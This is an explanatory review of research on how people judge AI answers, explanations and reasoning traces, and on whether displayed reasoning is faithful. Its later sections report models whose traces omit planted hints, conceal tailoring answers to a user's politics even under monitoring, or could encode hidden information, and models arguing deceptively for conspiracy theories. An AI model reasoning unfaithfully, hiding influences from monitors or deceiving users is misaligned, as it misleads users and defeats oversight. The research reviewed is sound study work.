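Probabilities helped only when people could use them to tell that an answer might be wrong. The puzzle-solving network often spread its probabilities across several options, so students could see that its answer was uncertain. On the law school questions, GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, a reasoning summary didn't improve people's scores on questions similar to those in the law school study. The two results may differ because Fernandes and colleagues' participants could ask the AI in chat to explain its answer whether or not they saw the summary, while students in Cohen and colleagues' answer-only group had only the AI's choice. A first explanation may help a lot, with a reasoning summary adding very little.

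### Missing steps are hard to see

Only some mistakes leave visible evidence in the text. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a moral situation, along with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The researchers had left the reasoning intact in some examples and edited it in the rest to remove a necessary step or add a contradiction or invented detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

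| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | *d′* | Agreement with the verdict, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | – | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 |

The *d′* column, calculated from the published percentages, measures how well people distinguished each kind of flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. They did about twice as well with contradictions and invented details as with missing steps. People could compare the invented details with the picture and description on the screen, so this doesn't mean two-thirds of readers would notice an invented court case or drug trial.

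When an explanation leaves out a step, readers have no incorrect statement to notice, and they may assume the writer thought the step was too obvious to mention. If a chatbot explains why a painkiller is safe for someone but omits its interaction with their blood pressure tablets, every sentence in the explanation can be true. Park and colleagues also examined ordinary explanations from six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw for every model, although they relied mainly on another AI model to identify the flaws.

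People who missed an error agreed with the verdict nearly as much (4.08 on average) as people who read sound reasoning (4.21). Those who reported the error agreed less (3.30). Spotting an error may protect people from a bad conclusion, or people who dislike a verdict may look harder for errors in the reasoning. Either way, moral verdicts don't have a clear right answer, so we can't use these ratings to measure how often people accepted a wrong one.

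The researchers also varied the tone with words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported an error in 40.5% of passages with a confident tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 50.4% with a hesitant tone, but their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence discourages scrutiny. That may be right, but these percentages seem to include the passages without errors, since they average 46%, while the rates for the three kinds of flawed passage average 58%. A confident tone could therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

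Layout also affects how well people spot errors, and people don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim and colleagues had 50 participants rate GPT-5's solutions in six formats. They also planted errors in some of the solutions and asked people to find the faulty step.

| Format | People who preferred it overall | Planted errors located | Correct solutions flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
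| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding errors. The best was plain steps, which people were also most willing to rely on.

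These percentages come from small samples. The 95.5% for plain steps is probably 21 out of 22, and the false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are probably 2 and 5 out of 26. The formats also didn't all contain the same errors. On the factual questions, for instance, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the series of smaller problems and the template. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences between formats are not.

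Participants did far better with plain steps than Park and colleagues' readers did with any kind of error. Every planted error was a wrong calculation or a false premise, so participants always had a faulty statement to find and never had to notice a missing step.

### When nobody asks the reader to look for errors

In both of those experiments, the researchers asked people to look for errors, but someone using a chatbot at home usually just wants an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no trivia questions with help from an AI called Theta, which answered half of them correctly. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The explanations were post hoc, since ChatGPT wrote them after the researchers asked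 it why a given answer was correct.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The last two columns give discrimination (*d′*) and acceptance bias (*c*), calculated from these percentages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
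| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The absolute figures are therefore unusual, but the differences between the rows are informative.

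Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with the AI. Across answers with and without sources, they raised acceptance of wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%. This compares 616 judgments with explanations and 616 without, and a rough 95% interval for the increase is 2 to 11 points. It is much stronger evidence than the small rise Palod and colleagues found with post-hoc explanations. Acceptance of right answers also rose, by 8.8 points. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same danger among 257 medical students, whose diagnoses improved with explanations when the AI was right and got worse when it was wrong.

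Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues invited participants to write one after any answer that didn't satisfy them. Participants did so after 65.3% of wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but after only 27.6% of those with an explanation. A follow-up question might have revealed the error, and the acceptance rates don't measure this lost opportunity.

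Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict the answer they were supposed to support. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. A reader could have caught the mistake by comparing the two numbers, without knowing anything about South America.

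People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and 73.2% when there was no explanation. So a contradiction seems to have roughly cancelled out the explanation's persuasive effect. But the researchers didn't create the contradictions on purpose, and the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that affected how believable their wrong answers were.

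Sources were the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. They cut wrong-answer acceptance by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's user can't take for granted.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that difference may exist because people who open links are already better at spotting errors. Those who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared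 with 25.8% in the online experiment. People may check more carefully when a researcher is watching.

### Bad reasoning for a right answer

Spotting a flaw doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, because an AI can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To test how people react to such reasoning, Sun and colleagues showed each of 68 participants six answers to factual questions, three with sound reasoning and three with deliberately flawed reasoning. In the flawed example they print, the AI correctly answers that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, but its reasoning puts the city in California before correctly placing it on the Atlantic.

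People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe no condition in which the answer was wrong, so people who rejected an answer because of its reasoning were apparently rejecting a right one. The difference therefore doesn't show that visible reasoning helps people catch wrong answers. Several participants commented that the reasoning didn't match the answer, and one wrote that this made them "more wary" even though the final answer seemed right.

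Their wariness was reasonable. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and readers can see a flaw in the reasoning behind 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, readers will see flaws in the reasoning for 6 wrong answers and 9 right ones. An answer with a visible flaw in its reasoning is then wrong 40% of the time, which is four times the usual rate, but it is still more likely to be right than wrong. These figures are invented, but in a case like this, a reader who finds a mistake has good reason to check the answer elsewhere and much less reason to assume the opposite.

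The same problem affects the experiment's results on confidence. Acceptance was 91% when the AI said nothing about its confidence. Adding a sentence in which it sounded sure of its reasoning raised acceptance to 96%, and adding one in which it sounded unsure lowered it to 84%. If all the answers were right, the unsure sentence only made people's decisions worse. We can't tell from this whether a confident sentence would have led people to accept more wrong answers.

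### Running the program

People can run an AI's code and see what it does, a check that most subjects lack, but *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work in which beginners accepted AI-written code without validating it. It also notes that amateur programmers have long tended to adjust code they don't fully understand until its output looks right. Studies conflict on whether checking results by eye catches errors or just makes people overconfident.

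Beginners find it hard just to read the code. In interviews and exercises for *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners often described AI-written code as unnatural or unfamiliar in style, and many resorted to tracing what it did.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether plain-language explanations help readers find an AI's errors. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming experience. Each read explanations of how an AI had analyzed some sales data. Participants could not see the code, but the researchers had checked that the explanations described it accurately and completely. The researchers also warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any shortcomings and offered a bonus to the best performers.

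Participants found some real flaws, including technical ones, but they found none consistently. Every participant missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot. For instance, most of these marketing professionals didn't notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it explained sudden peaks in sales. As in the experiment with moral situations, people were better at finding mistakes in the text than at noticing omissions.

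Running the code wouldn't have helped much. The AI had already rewritten its code until it ran without errors, so the remaining flaws were in its approach. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and divided the explanations into clearly marked steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with five of ten before. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it. Some participants found the alternatives too technical. Yet on half of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, often ones unrelated to the alternatives. With groups this small, the results suggest only that clear steps can make a simple mistake easier to see.

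Experience with code doesn't solve the problem either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what must be true at some point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

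Examples of what a program should do seem more promising. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports an experiment in which people evaluated AI-written code correctly 40% of the time with an ordinary assistant, and 84% and 64% of the time with two assistants that also showed them tests. A test pairs an input with the output the program should give, such as a shopping list and its total price. Someone who can't follow the code may still know how to work out the total.

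That only works if the person also checks the test. The AI wrote the tests too, and in one task the more successful assistant showed two tests that both had the wrong output. Participants didn't always catch such mistakes. If they misjudged a test, the assistant used that judgment to discard the correct programs, leaving none among its suggestions.

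## Is it length, fluency, confidence or detail that persuades?

Reasoning makes an answer longer, and it can also make it more fluent, more confident, and fuller of facts and arguments. Any of these changes could persuade readers. But a wrong answer can persuade people without any of them, so it helps to know how persuasive a bare answer is.

### A wrong answer on its own

Short wrong answers are very persuasive on subjects that people know little about. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about minor visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also see an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had told to answer briefly. The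 researchers picked questions that the model almost always got wrong, but they didn't tell it to mislead anyone, so its answers were ordinary hallucinations.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the other two columns.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
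|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI's answer shown, no money at stake | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI's answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

Almost nobody who saw the AI's answer said they didn't know. People also got questions wrong that they would have got right without the AI. Financial incentives made them more careful, but they still got 79% of the questions wrong. Some of those wrong answers may have been their own, so they followed the AI on at most that share of questions.

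Access to the AI also made people much more confident, even though its answers were only a few words long and gave no reasons. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average when no money was at stake was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

Few people have a firm view on the color of a cartoon turtle, and being wrong about it has almost no consequences for them. Several newer models also got most of these questions right, so the table doesn't show how often people go wrong with a current product. It suggests that when people want an answer and have none of their own, adding reasoning may do little to make the AI's answer more persuasive. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted only 54% of wrong answers that came without reasoning, possibly because they had to judge each answer rather than supply one.

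### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations. They showed 179 people answers that three older language models had given to multiple-choice and trivia questions. The models were right between half and two-thirds of the time, and their mistakes were ordinary ones. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just a sentence stating the model's confidence. People then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

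Participants gave higher estimates with a short explanation than with the sentence alone, and higher still with a long explanation, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the sentence alone, and their analysis moderately favors no real difference. In signal detection theory, the extra words shifted people's acceptance bias without improving their discrimination.

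Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy. That may be right, but a longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to pad a short explanation without adding reasons.

The result also seems to conflict with the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, where three paragraphs of reasoning were no more persuasive than one. This is possibly because each person in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues saw explanations of every length, so a short one may have looked thin beside the others, whereas the hiring experiment compared separate groups. The brief version in the hiring experiment was also nearly as long as some of the "long" explanations in the Steyvers experiment, and the first few dozen words may matter most. We can't infer much from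 either experiment about a raw trace of several thousand words.

### Fluency and confidence

A smooth style may make up for wrong content. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. Because the chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, users may have noticed the errors and forgiven them because the chatbot was pleasant to read, or they may have noticed neither the errors nor the style. A chatty manner seems to have a similar effect. In a study described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), people were less wary of a chatbot the more conversational it was.

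The evidence on stated confidence is better. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. For all three models, people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right closely followed this wording, even though the researchers had varied it without regard to the answer's likely accuracy.

The same habit could help readers if the wording reflected the model's actual confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 75% to 78% on the same measure. People who read the models' normal explanations scored only about 60%, so useful information in the probabilities was missing from the explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's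 probability, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with normal explanations.

This didn't help them choose better answers, because they had no better alternative to the AI's. On multiple-choice questions where people overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI 39%. A warning is more useful to someone who can ask a pharmacist or a lawyer instead.

Other studies of tone have had mixed results. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found no significant change in trust among 606 people when a chatbot expressed uncertainty or used more human-like wording. In a small experiment at Aalborg University, 24 people tended to see a confident chatbot as more competent, but some lost trust when it seemed too sure of itself and couldn't back up what it said. The results may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions.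 A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" gives people a reason to doubt its answer, but not necessarily a reason to distrust the chatbot itself. It may even seem more honest, as one Aalborg participant remarked.

### Reasons that explain nothing

An explanation may persuade just by being there. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copy machine to let someone go ahead of them. When the favor was small, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when given a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and 93% agreed when given an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Researchers call this kind of empty reason "placebic", after placebo.

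Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who got an empty explanation and four of the ten who got a real one. Both groups given explanations also tended to report more trust in the app.

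This result is weaker than it looks. With groups of ten, a gap of four people or more would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The "empty" explanation also included a promise that people would get the best result by following the recommendation, because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who followed the recommendation said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them regardless of the reason given for it.

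More recent work supports a narrower version of the idea. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which used an AI assistant that taught people chess, found that most explanations made users more satisfied, even when the explanations were poor or incorrect. Being satisfied with an explanation doesn't mean believing it, though, and a bad explanation can also make people trust a system less. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-recognition experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, found that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction were less likely to follow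 the AI than people who saw no explanation.

Empty reasons may be most persuasive when readers have nothing to compare them with. Most people have no opinion about how a diet algorithm works, but they can see what is in a picture and know what they think of a song, so they can disagree with an explanation about either.

### Arguments and facts

Most experiments on arguments use texts that researchers asked a model to write, often to mislead. A model told to defend a falsehood might be more persuasive than one that has made a mistake. But a model that writes a post-hoc explanation for its own wrong answer does something similar, since it also starts from a false conclusion and produces support for it.

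Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its true-or-false label. Their 589 participants rated how true statements were, from 1 to 5, and could revise each rating after seeing either the label alone or the label with an explanation. For news headlines, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. A wrong label lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the label accounted for about 70% of the combined effect.

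Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The deceptive arguments weren't necessarily better, because someone who already doubts a false headline has more room to change their rating when the AI says it is true than when the AI confirms that it is false.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found that conversations with an AI that argued for an answer were substantially more persuasive than a message that only stated the answer. They asked people questions about physics, probability and logic, then let them discuss some of the questions with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. When people didn't find out whether they had been right, an AI that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and it was no less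 persuasive than an AI that always argued for the right one. When people got feedback after each question, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 21% of the time.

However, the conversations also included flattery, the tactic most closely associated with success. A reasoning trace normally contains arguments but no flattery, so it may be less persuasive than a chat.

An argument can also weaken belief in something true. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short arguments for and against the answers to 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). The table averages the results from the two question sets. The ratings without an argument come from an earlier study that used the same questions.

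| What people read with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments in favor of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious after all. The rating scale may also have contributed. GPT-4o had to explain why each answer was plausible, and "plausible" was the label for a rating of 3. Right answers had averaged higher than that without an argument.

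Every kind of argument, even one that gave both sides, brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, however, dual explanations seemed to help. The results may differ because nearly everyone can judge a common-sense question unaided, so an argument is more likely to undermine a good judgment than to help someone who couldn't otherwise make one. Traces and dual explanations also seemed to undermine the judgment of people in Palod and colleagues' experiment who said they already knew the answer.

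### Do the facts have to be true?

The largest set of experiments on this question covers conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it in conversation. Nearly all the theories were false, so arguing for one usually meant trying to mislead. The table shows how far people's belief moved on a 100-point scale, and the share of the AI's factual claims that a fact-checking model judged false.

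| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

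True claims were not consistently more persuasive than false ones. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite instructions to promote them, and people's belief in them fell by 14.0 points.

Invented facts helped the AI mislead people, but it could still mislead them with few. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its effect in favor of conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, partly because it didn't really argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. Across models, a higher share of false claims didn't mean a larger effect. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's, but its effect was at least as large.

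Detail may persuade people more than truth does. The conversations with GPT-4o each contained about 35 claims, of which 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory. Costello and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that AI persuades people chiefly by supplying a lot of seemingly factual evidence, which nobody can check during a conversation. Their experiments didn't vary the number of claims, so they can't confirm this.

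Readers can detect fabrication to some extent. In an experiment with 419 people, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that readers rated genuine text as the most accurate, text with minor hallucinations as less accurate, and text with major hallucinations as the least accurate. A minor fabrication among true statements may therefore be harder to notice than a major one. The false beliefs also aren't necessarily hard to undo. After a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims, participants in the first conspiracy experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start.

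### What would a very long trace do?

Three psychological accounts could explain these findings, and they disagree about long traces.

One possible explanation is processing fluency, the idea that people tend to believe things that are easy to take in. This fits the results for the eloquent but inaccurate chatbot. If it also applies to reasoning traces, a raw trace, with its repetitions and abandoned attempts, should persuade people less than a neat summary. Experiments so far haven't found this. Readers in the small experiment by Palod and colleagues accepted slightly more answers with the trace than with the summary, and those in the larger study by Fernandes and colleagues trusted the AI about equally with either.

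Another account is that people who lack the time or motivation to think an argument through may rely on simple cues such as its length or tone, while people who read closely respond to its quality. If so, a long trace should impress people who skim it but help careful readers notice bad arguments. The length effect found by Steyvers and colleagues fits the first prediction. So does the improvement Marcoccia and colleagues found when they paid people for accuracy, though it was modest.

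The second half, that careful reading protects people, has less support. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying thought were the best at resisting, but Danry and colleagues found no reliable protection among people who did well on a test of resisting the obvious first answer. Careful reading should also favor the truth, yet Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true claims only when people were already very confident in their first answer. In the conspiracy experiments, participants picked theories they were unsure about and discussed them at length, and the AI could still persuade them of false ones.

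The likely reason is that a close reader can test an argument's logic but often can't test its facts. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the premises. An argument with sound logic and an invented premise would pass that test, so close reading should help more with a mistake in a calculation than with a fabricated drug trial.

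The third account is the illusion of understanding. People tend to think they understand things better than they do, and an explanation can strengthen that impression by making a subject feel familiar. On this account, a long trace should make readers especially confident in their understanding. But in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found the trace helpful for understanding much less often than the post-hoc explanation, so a trace may be a poor way to create the illusion. The film experiments are a bigger problem for this account, because people became far more confident after reading a short answer that explained nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people treat the AI's knowledge as partly their own, as earlier research found with internet searches. If so, the confidence comes from having an answer available and would appear with or without a trace.

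A raw trace is long, which may make it more convincing, but it also contains hesitations, which may make it less so. If these effects roughly cancel out, that could explain why Palod and colleagues found that traces changed acceptance of wrong answers very little. Researchers could test this by removing a trace's hesitations while keeping its length, or by shortening it while keeping the hesitations, but none of these experiments did either.

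## Does the displayed reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reader who sees a careful-looking trace may conclude that the model reached its answer carefully. That follows only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced the answer, and often it isn't. But either kind of trace can accompany a right or wrong answer, so faithfulness matters less to someone checking an answer than to someone trying to understand the model.

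*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write reasons that had no part in producing it. It may need the extra text to do its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may use its choice of words to encode information that human readers can't see. No single test detects all three, and a common one looks for the first.

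### Planting a hint

Researchers can't observe everything that leads a model to an answer, so they add an influence of their own and see whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a researcher asks which blood vessel carries oxygen-rich blood from the lungs to the heart, and the model correctly chooses the pulmonary vein. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of anatomy believes the answer is the pulmonary artery, and the model switches to that answer. Nothing else in the question has changed, so the professor's opinion probably caused the switch.

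The researcher then reads the second trace. If the professor's opinion appears there as a reason, the trace is faithful on this point. But the trace might instead contain the argument that arteries carry oxygen-rich blood, so the vessel must be an artery, with no mention of the professor. Many people half-remember that rule from school and don't know that the vessels of the lungs are an exception. They might well find the unfaithful trace more convincing than the faithful one, even though the answer is equally wrong.

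Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A trace that mentions the professor may still leave out other things that affected the answer, and the test would miss them because researchers only look for the influence they planted.

In 2023, before today's reasoning models existed, Miles Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team gave models either an answer suggested by a supposed expert or examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion or the pattern.

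In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace was not evidence of a complete one.

### How much depends on the hint and the judge

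Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models, most of them free to download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the traces behind those answers as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

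R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more blatant, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed in the meantime. The judging method made a large difference even within Young's study. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 68.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's traces, while a method that began with a keyword search found one in 98.9%. So none of these percentages measures how faithful a model is in general. Comparisons between hints within one study are more informative.

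| Hint given with the question | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The hints least often acknowledged in the traces were an earlier answer and an expert's opinion. Ordinary users supply these kinds of hint without meaning to, as when a tenant writes, "my landlord says I owe two months' notice, is that right?"

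Chance may partly explain the low figure in the first row. An unsure model can switch answers after any small change in wording, sometimes to the hinted answer. After the hint about an earlier conversation, models switched to the hinted answer on about 11% of questions. When Young only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, they switched to it on about 3%. If all the switches after the reordering were chance, chance could account for more than a quarter of the cases in the first row.

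People who read only the final answer learn less about what influenced it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in the traces and final answers of the same 12 models. When a model gave the hinted answer, keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the hinted answer 819 times, and none of those answers contained a keyword, though 93.0% of the traces did. But the keywords included "consistent" and "source", which can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons, so the search probably overstates how often the traces mention the hints.

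Both of Young's studies used full reasoning traces, not the summaries that ChatGPT and Claude display. A summary could easily omit a passing mention of a hint.

The reasoning that newer models display still leaves out influences on their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 downloadable models in August, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They planted evidence of a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and asked about matters like a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence appeared in the user's message or in material fetched by a tool, such as email, as either a plain summary or the raw messages.

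When an answer matched the user's preference, every model's trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if evidence of the preference came through a tool rather than the user's message. The same was true if the model had to infer the preference from raw messages. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. An assistant that can read someone's email could therefore give them an answer that suits their politics, along with reasoning that looks impartial.

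The public depends mostly on what developers publish for evidence of how faithful the leading commercial models' reasoning is. Davies and Bearman found in October 2026 that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, suggested that the model's reasoning traces were less faithful in some situations than those of an earlier model.

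### Does the trace affect the answer at all?

A trace could leave out some influences and still help to produce the answer, or it could be commentary with no effect on the answer. To find out, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three downloadable models for lists in which one obvious name nearly always appeared, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a reason to leave that name out into the model's trace. Some reasons were extreme, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, and others were plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned that name. The experiment produced 45,000 lists, 30,000 of them with an inserted reason.

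| | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious name listed, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Obvious name listed, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Obvious name listed, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Model later gave the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Model later gave the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

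With the inserted text in their traces, these models left the obvious name off most lists, so they do act on what their traces contain. This result doesn't show how much they depend on the traces they write themselves.

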